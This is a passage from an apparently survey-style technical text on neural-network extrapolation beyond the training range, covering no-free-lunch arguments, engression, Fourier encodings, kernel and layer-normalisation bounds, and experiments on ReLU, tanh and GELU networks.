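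The experiments show the same shortfall. For the fitted polynomials, the formula gives a minimum width of 0.017, but selecting with 100 examples from a strip 0.02 wide found the best model in only 66% of trials, worse than cross-validation. The success rate was 90% at a width of 0.16 and 99% at 0.64, a fifth of the width of the training range. The perfect score came from a strip as wide as the whole training range.

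The strip also requires answers from outside the training range, and anyone who can measure there can extend the training range instead. If no new data are available, one can train on all but the outermost examples and test the candidates on those, which is a small extrapolation. The strip cannot separate candidates that agree up to its outer edge and diverge beyond it. It can also rank only the models included in the comparison, and in this experiment one of the four was exactly right.

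### The no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved for supervised learning in the 1990s, also imply that data alone cannot justify a prediction. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Suppose we have tasted six and want to predict whether the other two are tasty. Those two can be labeled in four ways. Any prediction is right about both bowls in one of the four cases, right about one bowl in two cases, and wrong about both in the remaining case. Averaged over the four cases, every learning method has an error of one half on these two bowls.

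The averaging gives every possible labelling equal weight, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They keep a weaker lesson, that no method that takes only data as input can succeed everywhere. They say standard methods also take a model, or list of candidate functions, as input, and are justified only relative to that model. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert comes close to this view, arguing that error on unseen inputs depends on how well the learning method aligns with the target functions that are actually likely given the data.

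The no free lunch theorems weight all target functions equally. Under that weighting, an unseen input at 0.37, in the middle of the training range, is as unpredictable as one at 3, outside it. Networks predict well at the first and badly at the second, so the theorems cannot explain why networks do worse outside the range.

Aguilar and colleagues point out that each of the two obstacles has a remedy that does not work on the other. Assuming that the target is smooth or simple removes the no-free-lunch problem, because seen inputs then carry information about their neighbours, but it does not help to choose between the sine and p, which are both smooth and simple. Collecting data beyond the training range separates the sine from p, but the no-free-lunch problem remains, because the new data still carry no information about the remaining inputs when all targets are weighted equally. Lattimore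 and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue for a universal bias towards targets with short descriptions in place of knowledge about each domain. Such a bias is a good answer to the no-free-lunch problem, but it would help little in choosing between the sine and p, since each can be described in a line of text.

### Assuming a structure openly

Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) state in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* that there is no information in regions without data, and that any guarantee there requires added assumptions. The theory they review assumes that the excess of a quantity over a high threshold follows a generalized Pareto distribution, which has one parameter for scale and one for how heavy the tail is. Fitting these parameters to the largest observations gives probabilities for values nobody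 has yet observed.

Assumptions differ in how tightly they constrain the continuation. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) measures this by extrapolation uncertainty, which is the most that two functions can differ at a distance of up to δ outside the training range if both satisfy the assumption and agree on the training range. For linear functions it is 0. For functions that change by at most L per unit it is 2Lδ, because one may rise at the maximum rate while the other falls. For increasing functions it is infinite. For functions with a known period, which a Fourier encoding at the right frequency assumes, it is 0 once the training range covers a full period.

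Zero uncertainty about the continuation is not always useful in practice. *ANGLE* (2026), which adapts Shen and Meinshausen's method to the prediction of angles, assumes real-analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point. If two such functions agree exactly on an interval, they agree everywhere on their common connected domain. The sine and p are both real-analytic, so exact knowledge of the target on [−π, π] would settle the choice between them. In practice, the only sign within that interval that they differ by 796 at 3π is a discrepancy of 0.007 at its edge.

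Engression, the method of Shen and Meinshausen, assumes Y = g(X + η), where the noise η shifts the input before g acts on it. The usual assumption is Y = g(X) + η, where the noise shifts the answer. Suppose the training inputs end at 2 and η ranges from −1 to 1. The answers recorded at x = 2 are then values of g at points between 1 and 3. If g is increasing, the largest of these answers come from the largest shifts, so they carry information about g beyond the training range. To extract it, engression trains a network to reproduce the whole distribution of answers at each x, not just the average.

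They prove that, with unlimited data, this recovers g exactly up to the edge of the training range plus the largest possible shift. The theorem requires symmetric noise and a g that is strictly monotone, twice differentiable and not linear. A larger maximum shift recovers g further out, and unbounded noise recovers it everywhere. Proposition 1 does not rule this out, because it assumes noise on the output. With noise on the input, two candidates that differ just past the edge already produce different outputs inside it. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) uses noise inside the function for a related problem, in which the training data vary one input at a time while the others stay at zero, and the test data vary several together.

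When the noise is added to the output, engression loses this advantage. Shen and Meinshausen analyse a quadratic target observed at only two inputs. Ordinary regression with a quadratic then has infinitely many solutions, and its error elsewhere can be arbitrarily large. Engression instead converges to the straight line through the average outputs at the two points, so its error at any given input is limited. For x + x² observed at 1 and 2, that line is 4x − 2, which gives 38 at x = 10, where the true value is 110.

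They also compared methods on 590 splits of real data from climate science, biology, public health and other fields, tuning the network methods by cross-validation inside the training range and always testing outside it. Engression's squared error was more than 10% above the best method's in 28% of the splits, against 56% for a network trained on squared error and 54% for linear regression. It was more than double the best method's in 3% of the splits, against 25% for the network and 11% for linear regression. Each variable in a pair was used to predict the other, so the assumption about the noise cannot have held exactly in every case. The near-linear fallback probably accounts for part of the gain, since linear models often came second.

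## Proofs about bounded encodings and bounded kernels

For a ReLU network on the raw input, K(x, x) grows in proportion to x² + 1, which lets the predictions grow without limit. A Fourier encoding removes this growth because every encoded input has the same norm.

### Why the kernel becomes stationary

Take two inputs x and x' and compute the dot product of their codes. Frequency b_j contributes a product of two cosines plus a product of two sines. Since cos α cos β + sin α sin β = cos(α − β), the dot product is

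$$\gamma(x)\cdot\gamma(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j^2\cos\big(2\pi b_j(x-x')\big).$$

The dot product of two codes depends on the inputs only through their difference. Setting x' = x makes every cosine 1, so every code has squared length Σ a_j². All the codes therefore lie on one sphere, which is a circle when there is a single frequency.

Tancik and colleagues combine this with the fact that an MLP's NTK depends on two inputs only through their dot product and their lengths, so it is not stationary on the raw input. When the MLP receives codes, the lengths are constant and the dot product depends only on x − x'. The kernel of the whole network therefore depends only on x − x', which makes it stationary.

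For example, an encoding with one frequency b and amplitude 1 gives a periodic ReLU kernel. Appending a 1 to the code accounts for the constants in the hidden units and gives the extended code length √2. The angle θ between two extended codes satisfies cos θ = (1 + cos 2πbd)/2, where d = x − x'. The kernel is 2h(θ), with h as in the formula for the raw input. It equals 2 at d = 0, drops to 0.32 after half a period and returns to 2 after a full period.

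Tancik and colleagues wanted a stationary kernel because an object in a picture should be equally easy to learn wherever it appears. In their test, a plain MLP learned a bump centred at zero well but learned the same bump poorly when it was shifted sideways. A single-frequency encoding removed the difference.

### The bound on predictions

Any kernel is a dot product of feature vectors, K(x, x') = ψ(x)·ψ(x'). For the NTK, ψ(x) is the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If K(x, x) never exceeds C, then the norm of ψ(x) never exceeds √C.

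Let **K** be the matrix of kernel values between training points, λ its smallest eigenvalue, and y the list of n training answers. Kernel regression gives the training points the weights α = **K**⁻¹y. The prediction is then f(x) = ψ(x)·w, where w = Σ α_i ψ(x_i), and the squared length of w is

$$\|w\|^2 = \alpha^\top \mathbf{K}\,\alpha = y^\top \mathbf{K}^{-1} y \;\le\; \frac{\|y\|^2}{\lambda} \;\le\; \frac{n\,\max_i |y_i|^2}{\lambda}.$$

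A dot product is at most the product of the two lengths, so

$$|f(x)| \;\le\; \|\psi(x)\|\,\|w\| \;\le\; \max_i|y_i|\,\sqrt{\frac{nC}{\lambda}}.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on x, so the bound holds at any distance from the data. For a stationary kernel, C is K(x, x), which is the same for every x.

The earlier example used the kernel exp(−(x − x')²) with the answers 1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1. There, C = 1 and λ = 0.63, so the bound is 3.56. The prediction's largest value is 2.01. Most of the gap comes from the last step in bounding w, since keeping yᵀ**K**⁻¹y gives a bound of 2.02.

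The bound can also be very loose. If the second training point moves from 1 to 0.1, the two inputs become almost identical under the kernel while their answers still differ by 1. The smallest eigenvalue falls to 0.01 and the bound rises to 28. The prediction peaks at 5.3, more than twice the largest training answer. A bounded kernel keeps predictions finite, but they can still be large if similar inputs have different answers.

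Networks of ordinary size need no kernel theory to be bounded on a Fourier code. The codes lie on a sphere, which is a closed and bounded set, and a continuous function on such a set has a largest and a smallest value. For one hidden layer of ReLUs and codes of length R, the limit is explicit:

$$|f(x)| \le |c| + \sum_j |v_j|\big(\|w_j\|R + |b_j|\big),$$

where b_j is here the constant in unit j. This holds for trained and untrained weights alike. Its size depends on the weights, though, whereas the kernel bound depends on the training data and can be computed before any training.

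Both arguments limit the size of a prediction a long way from the data, and neither determines its value. That depends on the frequencies.

### One frequency, or whole multiples of one

If every frequency is a whole multiple of 1/P, the network's output repeats exactly with period P. The network is therefore as accurate outside the training range as inside, provided that the target has the same period and the training range covers a full one. The single frequency 1/P is enough to approximate any continuous function with period P, not only sine waves, because the encoding maps each period onto a circle and the network can approximate any continuous function on that circle.

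If the target does not have period P, the network still repeats itself. For example, a network trained on y = x for x from 0 to 10 with P = 10 receives the same encoding for 12 as for 2, so it predicts about 2 at 12. Its predictions are about 10 too low between 10 and 20, and about 20 too low between 20 and 30. The predictions stay bounded, but the error grows by about 10 with each period.

This target causes trouble inside the training range too. The inputs 0 and 10 have the same code but different answers, 0 and 10, so no network can fit both. If both are in the training set, two rows of **K** are identical, λ is zero, and the kernel bound gives no limit. If the examples stop just short of the ends, λ is positive but tiny, and the prediction has to drop from nearly 10 to nearly 0 over a short arc. So if the range is exactly one period long, a poor fit at its two ends is a sign that the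 period is wrong.

How much of the circle the training data must cover depends on the model that takes the code as input. Aguilar and colleagues prove that the extrapolation error is zero if some function in the model class gives the right answer from the code at every x, inside and outside the training range, and training finds that function. For a linear model with the code (sin x, cos x), two noiseless examples at random inputs are enough to learn the target sin x. That is why least squares could continue the sine from [−π, 0], half of its period. An MLP trained on the same half circle has no such guarantee, because many functions of the code fit that half and differ on the other.

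Aguilar and colleagues therefore list coverage as a third requirement, beside an encoding that suits the target and a model class that can express the target in terms of the code. Coverage takes much more data when there are several periodic inputs. The codes for d such inputs fill a product of d circles, and cutting each circle into M arcs gives M^d cells, each of which needs data. In their experiments M was about 4, which means 256 examples for four inputs and 65,536 for eight.

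### A period longer than the training range

If the inputs for the same target, y = x on [0, 10], are encoded with period 40, the training codes fill a quarter of the circle. Inputs from 10 to 40 fall on the other three quarters, where there are no examples. Over that range the network's output must go from 10 back to 0, because x = 40 has the same code as x = 0.

The ReLU kernel determines the predictions outside the training range. For infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, trained on the three examples at 0, 5 and 10, the average prediction is 10.0 at x = 12, 5.3 at x = 20 and −0.6 at x = 30. It returns to 0 at x = 40, which has the same encoding as x = 0, and the pattern then repeats.

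Even if the target had period 40, the training data would not have determined it on the unseen arc. Choosing a period longer than the training range therefore brings back the original problem in new coordinates, and with a very long period the problem is almost the same. If P = 1,000, the code of 10 is (0.998, 0.063). Over the whole training range, the first number barely changes and the second is proportional to x to within 0.1%. The network in effect receives the raw input, scaled down, and the second number starts to turn back only after hundreds of units.

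An encoding that combines long and short periods only partly repeats outside the training range. With periods 40 and 10, the input 12 has the same period-10 components as the input 2, but its period-40 components match no training input.

### Many random frequencies

Draw the frequencies from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s, and scale the amplitudes so that the codes have length 1. The dot product of two codes is then the average of cos(2πb_j d) over the frequencies, and as their number grows it approaches

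$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(2\pi b d)\big] = e^{-2\pi^2 s^2 d^2}.$$

This is an instance of Bochner's theorem. As *Data-driven Random Fourier Features using Stein Effect* (2017) states it, a continuous function of x − x' is a valid kernel if and only if it is the Fourier transform of a positive finite measure. *Gauss-Legendre Features for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) expresses frequencies in cycles per unit of x, as the Fourier encoding does, and treats the measure as a probability distribution over them. So each distribution of frequencies corresponds to one stationary kernel, and a Gaussian distribution corresponds to the Gaussian kernel.

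Similarity falls to 1% at a distance of about 0.48/s. Tancik and colleagues found that a spread of s = 10 worked best for photographs, with coordinates that run from 0 to 1 across 512 pixels. At that setting, the codes of two points 25 pixels apart have a similarity of about 1%.

Far beyond the training range, the code of x is at right angles to every training code. The network's kernel K(x, x_i) then has the same value k for every training point x_i, so the prediction is a constant, k times the sum of the weights α_i. With a plain Gaussian kernel, k is zero and the prediction fades to zero. In a ReLU network with biases, adding the bias input to the codes reduces the angle between them from 90 to 60 degrees, and k is 0.47 times K(x, x).

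For y = x at 0, 5 and 10 with s = 0.05, the constant is 3.4. It lies between 0, the average output before training, and 5, the mean of the training answers. If the n training inputs were also far from one another, the constant would be the mean answer multiplied by 0.47n/(0.53 + 0.47n). That factor is 0.73 for three examples and 0.99 for a hundred.

| x | true value | one frequency, period 40 | random frequencies, s = 0.05 |
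|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 10.0 | 8.1 |
| 15 | 15 | 8.9 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 20 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| 30 | 30 | −0.6 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 40 | 0.0 | 3.4 |

With a smaller spread, the prediction still becomes constant, but farther from the training data. With s = 0.005, similarity takes about 100 units to fade, and over that distance the codes move along a nearly straight line, as they do with a very long period.

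Real encodings have finitely many frequencies, so the dot products keep fluctuating around zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√(2m), or 0.04 for the 256 frequencies that Tancik and colleagues used. The prediction therefore fluctuates around its constant. The target's behaviour outside the training range does not affect the prediction, so even a perfectly periodic target gets the same flat continuation as any other.

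### Keeping the raw coordinate beside the code

Many practitioners give the network both the code and the raw number. Hu and Senocak (2025) do this in *A physics-constrained neural solver for incompressible flows without labeled data*, where a network maps position and time to a fluid's velocity and pressure. The flow is almost uniform far from an obstacle, and they worry that randomly drawn frequencies may not cover such nearly constant or linear behaviour. They therefore append the original coordinates to Gaussian Fourier codes with s = 1.

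The reason is sensible, but the raw coordinate undoes the boundedness of the code. The squared length of the network's input is now Σ a_j² + x², which grows with x, so no constant C limits K(x, x). In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, unit j computes w_j x + u_j·γ(x) + b_j, where w_j and u_j are its weights on the raw coordinate and on the code. The code's contribution is bounded, so far enough out the sign of w_j x decides whether the unit is on. If no w_j is exactly zero, the output far to the right is

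$$f(x) = p\,x + q + r\cdot\gamma(x),$$

a straight line plus a weighted sum of the code's own sines and cosines.

This form suits a target such as x + sin x, and its linear part also lets networks extrapolate y = x approximately. Infinitely wide networks trained on the same three examples, with a period-10 code and the raw coordinate as inputs, predict on average 11.9 at x = 12 and 39.6 at x = 40. The raw coordinate also distinguishes x = 0 from x = 10, which have the same period-10 code.

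The same line makes predictions worse when the target is periodic. If the answers come from cos(2πx/10), they are 1, −1 and 1, and the line gives the average prediction a slope of −0.007 per unit of x. The error is small at x = 20, where the prediction is 0.87 and the true value is 1. At x = 1,000 the true value is still 1, but the prediction is about −6. A periodic code alone would have given 1 there, because it encodes 1,000 the same way as 0.

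Hu and Senocak's networks would have bounded output because they use tanh activations. Far outside the training range, the raw coordinate dominates the encoding, and the prediction flattens to a constant, as it does for any tanh network on the raw input. Including the raw coordinate therefore makes the network lose its periodicity, but the output stays bounded. Losing either property would not affect the application, because Hu and Senocak only want the flow inside the region where they train.

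### Layer normalisation, the other route to a bounded kernel

Ziomek and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3.2 that one layer normalisation, anywhere in an infinitely wide fully connected network, keeps K(x, x) below some constant C for every x. The theorem covers the same activations for which they proved that K(x, x) grows without layer normalisation.

The proof tracks the size of x through the forward and backward passes. In the forward pass, normalisation cancels the size of x, so later layers receive values of a fixed scale. In the backward pass, the derivatives for the earlier layers contain factors that grow with x, but normalisation divides them by the standard deviation of the layer's values, which grows at the same rate, so the ratio tends to a finite limit.

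In a network with one hidden layer, layer normalisation just before the ReLU removes the two length factors from the kernel ‖x̂‖‖x̂'‖h(θ), leaving h(θ). This amounts to rescaling the extended input (x, 1) to length 1, which places the number line on a half circle. As x grows, its point approaches the end of the half circle. Layer normalisation thus acts as a bounded, non-periodic encoding, much like tanh(x). After training on y = x at 0, 5 and 10, the average prediction is 10.1 at x = 12 and levels off at 10.7 for larger x.

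Once C exists, the bound derived above applies. This is their Theorem 3.3, which shows that for any finite training set, the average prediction after training to convergence is bounded over all inputs. In the three-example case, C is 1 and λ is 0.019, so the bound is 127, about twelve times the largest value the prediction takes.

The formula printed in Theorem 3.3 differs from the derived one. It reads

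$$n\sqrt{\frac{C\,\max_i|y_i|}{\lambda}},$$

with the largest answer under the square root. This cannot be right, because doubling every training answer doubles every prediction but raises this expression by only 41%. A single example with the answer 4 is a counterexample. If the normalisation comes right after the first layer, K(x, x) is the same for every x, so λ = C and the printed bound is 2, although the trained network predicts 4 at the training point. The slip arises in the proof, where the length of the list of answers should be at most √n·max|y_i| and appears instead as √(n·max|y_i|). The conclusion that predictions stay bounded survives with the derived formula.

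Ziomek and colleagues also prove that the architecture alone cannot guarantee a bound (Proposition 3.4). Before the normalisation, they insert a layer that carries the original values, their negatives, and two very large constants of opposite sign. The constants dominate the standard deviation, so normalisation divides every training input by nearly the same number, and the next layer undoes the division. The network then fits the data exactly as an unnormalised one would, and its output keeps growing in the same way until the inputs are about as large as the constants.

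Any one network of this kind is still bounded, since the inputs eventually outgrow its constants. But the constants can be arbitrarily large, so no single bound covers all the networks that fit the data. Similarly, with Fourier codes, a network can match every training example and still give an arbitrarily large output at a code that no example has. In both cases the kernel bound depends on gradient descent from a random start, which does not lead to such weights in the infinitely wide limit.

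The theorems also cover smooth relatives of the ReLU, such as GELU and Swish. They extend to convolutional and attention networks if these networks begin with a linear layer followed by normalisation. Ziomek and colleagues tested the idea on several tasks, including one with proteins larger than any in the training set, and found smaller errors with normalisation than without. But they note that a stable extrapolation "does not need to be always correct". They give the example of data with a linear trend that should continue far beyond the training range, where a bounded prediction must eventually be wrong.

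## Experiments on networks fed the raw input

The proof that a ReLU network soon follows a straight line covers only infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. To test ordinary networks, Xu and colleagues trained networks with more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings. The networks had two or four layers of weights and widths from 64 to 512. The training inputs had one, two or eight variables, each between −1 and 1.

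For each trained network they chose 5,000 random directions from the origin. Along each direction they started at the edge of the training range, recorded the predictions at about 100 evenly spaced points beyond it, and fitted a straight line to them. They measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in the predictions that the line accounts for, which is 1 for a perfect line. More than 96% of the R² values were above 0.99. (Xu and colleagues write "always" in their main text, but the 96% comes from their appendix.)

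A straight line can also fit a curved function well over such a long stretch. A line fitted to x² between 1 and 11, for example, has an R² of 0.96. With an R² of 0.99, the predictions were nearly straight, but they may have curved slightly.

### Which targets the networks continue

Xu and colleagues trained networks on four kinds of nonlinear target: quadratics, sums of cosines, sums of square roots, and the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the inputs. When tested on inputs as large as 10, the networks failed on the quadratics, cosines and square roots. They succeeded with suitable settings on the L1 norm, which is linear along every ray from the origin, but the error depended heavily on those settings.

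Linear targets were easier, and the networks extrapolated them well across many settings. The training inputs reached 5 or 10 in each variable, and the test inputs reached 20 or 50. To test how much the coverage of directions matters, Xu and colleagues then restricted the training data, either by fixing the first variable at 0.1 or by keeping some or all of the variables only positive or only negative. The extrapolation error was much larger with these restrictions.

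The failure with the fixed variable is unsurprising, because no method could learn the effect of a variable that never changes. The failure with positive inputs matches the result for infinitely wide networks, where positive inputs alone did not determine the slope for negative inputs.

Ziyin and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on activations. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 units to learn x, tanh x, sin x or x² from inputs between −5 and 5, excluding those between −1 and 1. Over 21 runs for each case, the ReLU networks diverged outside the training range and the tanh networks levelled off, as the theorems predict. They also trained ReLU and tanh networks on the weekly temperature of Minamitorishima, an island south of Tokyo. Neither kind could fit the record or extrapolate it meaningfully.

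Matching the activation to the target helps extrapolation. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, tanh networks extrapolated tanh well if the training range was wide enough. With a range that wide, though, the networks had to predict little more than a constant outside it, since tanh is almost flat beyond 3. Networks that squared their weighted sums extrapolated quadratics well with two layers but not with four, because squaring three times produces polynomials of degree up to 8. Choosing the right activation therefore requires knowing the shape of the target.

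Many current transformers, the networks behind language models, use the GELU activation, which is close to zero for large negative inputs and close to a straight line for large positive ones. Although a single GELU unit is nearly flat on one side, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) found in *Exactness at Inference* that a whole network usually grows on both. They trained a network of 64 GELU units on x² between −3 and 3. In the trained network, 34 units had positive input weights and grew to the right, and 30 had negative ones and grew to the left. The network's final slopes were 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left, and at x = 200 it gave about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000.

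They repeated this with 15 networks of widths from 4 to 128, and the outputs of 14 grew without limit on both sides of the training range. The exception's output went flat on the left because all its input weights were positive. It also fitted its training data worst among the networks of its width.

Rocha and colleagues also trained a sigmoid network on the same data. The sigmoid is an S-shaped activation like tanh, but its limits are 0 and 1. The predictions levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the largest training answer was 9. Some units had not yet saturated at the edge of the training range, so the output kept rising until they did. A bounded network can therefore follow a trend some way past the training range before it flattens. Rocha and colleagues count |x| among the successes because a ReLU network extrapolates it with essentially no error if the crease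 at 0 lies inside the training range.

### Images and text: a drift towards a constant

Most practical networks take images or text as input. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as these inputs became less familiar, predictions tended to move towards the best constant guess, which seems to contradict straight-line growth. The best constant guess is the single output that gives the lowest average training loss when the network must ignore its input. It is the mean training answer for squared error, and the frequency of each class in the training data for a classifier.

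The experiments used eight datasets and three loss functions. The image networks were convolutional, and the text network was DistilBERT, a small transformer. The unfamiliar inputs included blurred faces, sketches of objects that the network had seen only as photographs, and product reviews by reviewers who were not in the training data.

To measure unfamiliarity, Kang and colleagues trained a second, simple classifier to tell the training inputs from the test inputs. Their score is the average probability this classifier gives to the correct answer on the test inputs. A score of 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell the two sets apart, and a score of 1 means it always can. As the score rose, the network's predictions moved closer to the best constant guess.

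The score measures how easily two sets can be told apart, which is not exactly how far one lies outside the other. Kang and colleagues give the example of a test set containing only one distinctive kind of training example, which would get a high score even though the network would probably handle it well. Distances to the constant guess are also comparable between test sets only if the sets have similar answers.

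The result for product reviews, one of the eight datasets, calls for more caution. To enlarge the shift, Kang and colleagues kept only the test examples that were classified wrongly. Classifiers are often less certain about examples they get wrong, so this selection alone could bring the predictions closer to the constant guess.

Their explanation is that a trained network weakens the signals from unfamiliar inputs. Each layer's weight matrix responds strongly to only a few directions, and the signals from training inputs lie mostly along them. Signals from unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside those directions, so multiplying them by the weights gives a smaller result, and the shrinkage accumulates from layer to layer. Near the output, little of the input's signal remains, and the biases, the constants that each layer adds, determine the prediction.

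Kang and colleagues checked both parts of this account. In networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, the signal in the later layers shrank as they rotated the digits further or added more noise to the photographs. When they set the signal at a late layer to zero, the output closely matched the best constant guess. The trends were similar with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

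To explain why the biases should amount to the best constant guess, Kang and colleagues analysed a two-class ReLU network whose only bias is added at the output. They proved that training makes this bias proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the examples closest to the decision boundary. The bias therefore reflects the class frequencies only if those examples have roughly the same balance of classes as the whole training set, which is plausible but not guaranteed by the proof.

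Kang and colleagues also report two exceptions. Adversarial images, which an algorithm alters slightly to mislead the network, produced larger internal signals than ordinary images and predictions further from the constant guess. The other was a network that estimated age from photographs of faces. Blurring the photographs moved its predictions towards the constant, but adding impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, moved them away from it, towards higher ages. They suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

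### Classifiers that grow certain

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that if you multiply almost any input by larger and larger numbers, a ReLU classifier's confidence in one of its classes approaches 100%.

The proof follows from the straight-line behaviour of ReLU networks. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. Far enough along a ray, every score is a straight line in α, so the class with the steepest line eventually has the highest score, and its lead grows linearly with α. If two classes have slopes of 0.5 and 0.3 and equal intercepts, the lead at α = 35 is 7, and the softmax gives the leading class a probability of 99.9%. The proof requires only that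 no two classes have identical slopes in any linear region, a condition Hein and colleagues consider very weak.

They tested this on images of random noise, multiplying each image's pixel values until the network was 99.9% confident in its classification. Their networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and small photographs in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). The table shows the median multiplier and the average confidence on ordinary test images and on smoothed noise that they did not multiply.

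| Training data | Confidence on test images | Confidence on smoothed noise | Median multiplier for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.0% | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 9.9 |

In the table, every network was less confident on noise of ordinary size than on its test images, as Kang and colleagues would predict. Its confidence was still far above the 10% for CIFAR-10 and 1% for CIFAR-100 that a constant guess would give. On enlarged inputs, the same kind of network became almost certain.

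### Size and direction

A single formula accounts for both findings. Consider a ReLU network with no biases except a constant b at the output, which is the kind that Kang and colleagues analysed. Since a ReLU's output scales with its input, the whole network satisfies

$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha\, s(x) + b,$$

where s(x) is the signal that the input x produces at the last layer. If x is unfamiliar but of ordinary size, s(x) tends to be small and the output is close to b. If α then increases, the first term eventually outweighs b, unless s(x) is exactly zero.

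Suppose a two-class network has b = 0 and gives familiar images a score of 8, which corresponds to 99.97% confidence. Adding noise to one image lowers its score to 0.4 and the confidence to 60%. Multiplying every pixel of the noisy image by 20 restores the score to 8 and the confidence to 99.97%, although the image is no more familiar than before.

An input with more variables can be unfamiliar in more ways. With one variable there are only two directions, left and right, so if the training range covers both, a new input outside it has to be larger in magnitude. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 variables, and two random directions in that space are almost at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.02. An image can therefore keep its overall size while most of its content changes to something the weights barely respond to.

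Bounded outputs do not fully explain the difference. Rocha and colleagues cite them as part of the explanation because a softmax cannot diverge, but a bounded probability can still approach certainty, which is far from the constant guess. Rocha and colleagues also mention normalisation layers, but Kang and colleagues saw the drift without them, so these layers cannot be essential to it.

An input's size and direction do not explain every case. Hein and colleagues also capped the pixel values of their enlarged noise images at 1, the maximum for a real image, and the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the capped images. At a multiplier of 8, the cap sets about 88% of the values to 1, which leaves a nearly white image. Like the adversarial images and the impulse noise, these images show that an unfamiliar input of ordinary size can still produce a strong signal.

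The evidence for the drift also comes from networks that are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The largest networks Kang and colleagues used were DistilBERT and ResNet50, a standard image classifier. Their experiments do not show how far the drift carries over to the large pretrained models now in use.

### One layer normalisation in practice

The proof by Hein and colleagues does not cover networks with layer normalisation, because these networks are not piecewise linear. Ziomek and colleagues proved that a single layer-normalisation layer bounds the average prediction of an infinitely wide network. They also tested such a layer in networks with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units.

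On one-dimensional sine, linear and quadratic data, the plain network continued the trend at the edge of the training range, while every network with layer normalisation soon levelled off. The position of the normalisation within the network made little difference.

Their protein experiment used 45,730 examples with nine measured properties each. The task was to predict how far the atoms in a protein structure deviate from a reference structure. The training set held only proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, and the extrapolation test used the larger ones. They also compared against XGBoost, a widely used method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees.

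| Method | R² inside the range | R² on larger proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Network with layer normalisation | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Plain network | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.27 |

R² here compares a method's squared error with that of always predicting the mean of the test answers, which would score 0. The network with layer normalisation therefore did much better than any constant guess, and its squared error on the larger proteins was 28% lower than the plain network's. The plain network made more extreme predictions. Every network's error grew with protein size, but the plain network's grew fastest.

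Each XGBoost tree can output only a fixed set of values, so the model's predictions are always bounded, yet it did worst on the larger proteins. A bounded output is therefore not enough, and layer normalisation must have contributed something more in this case. The normalised network may have made better use of the properties that remained informative for large proteins, but the experiment did not test this.

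In the third experiment, Ziomek and colleagues trained networks to estimate age from photographs of the faces of people labelled White, Black, Asian or Indian, then tested them on people labelled "Others". A network with one layer normalisation before the first hidden layer reached an R² of 0.47 on the new group, against 0.68 on the familiar ones. The plain network did about as well on the familiar groups but clearly worse on the new one. This is a milder kind of extrapolation than the protein test, because the new faces need not lie outside the training range in any measured quantity.

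### Why a bounded guess can win

*A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) tests neural networks on the settlement of soil under a load, which is fast at first and then slows. Three networks with different activations trained on the first two years of data and then predicted settlement up to year ten. Their root-mean-square errors on the training data were 2 to 3 millimetres. After year two, the error was 104 millimetres for ReLU and 32 for tanh and sigmoid.

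The tanh and sigmoid networks did best because their output levels off, as the soil's settlement does, but they levelled off too early. Suppose, for illustration, that the settlement after t years is 100(1 − e^(−t/2)) millimetres, which is 63 at two years and 99 at ten. A network that continues in a straight line at the two-year slope reaches 210 by year ten, and its root-mean-square error over those eight years is 57. A network that stays at 63 has an error of 29, though it misses the last third of the settlement.

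A flat prediction has a low squared error when the answers outside the training range stay close to those inside it. That is probably true of the ages of people in a new group of photographs, but not of the values of x². At x = 200, the sigmoid network of Rocha and colleagues would be off by more than 99% and the GELU network by 97%.

A network can also be designed so that its constant guess is useful. Kang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 to predict a reward of 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the best constant guess is −3.5 for every class and 0 for declining. As they added noise to the images, the predictions moved towards these values and the network declined more often. An ordinary classifier that could also decline almost never did, because its constant guess is the frequency of each class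 in its training data, where declining was never the correct answer.

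## Experiments with fixed Fourier encodings on functions with known answers

When the target function is a known formula, researchers can measure a network's error at any input, however far outside the training range. Aguilar and colleagues used the sine function to compare two inputs, x itself and the pair (sin x, cos x), while keeping everything else the same. They trained an MLP with five hidden layers of 256 tanh units on 128 noiseless values of sin x between −π and π, then tested it between π and 3π. They ran each version from three random starts.

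Inside the training range, both versions had an average error of 0.3%. Outside it, the error was 155.9% with the raw input and 0.3% with the Fourier encoding. A network that always outputs 1, the sine's peak value, has an error of 157%, so the raw-input network did about as badly as that.

### When the answer is one of the inputs

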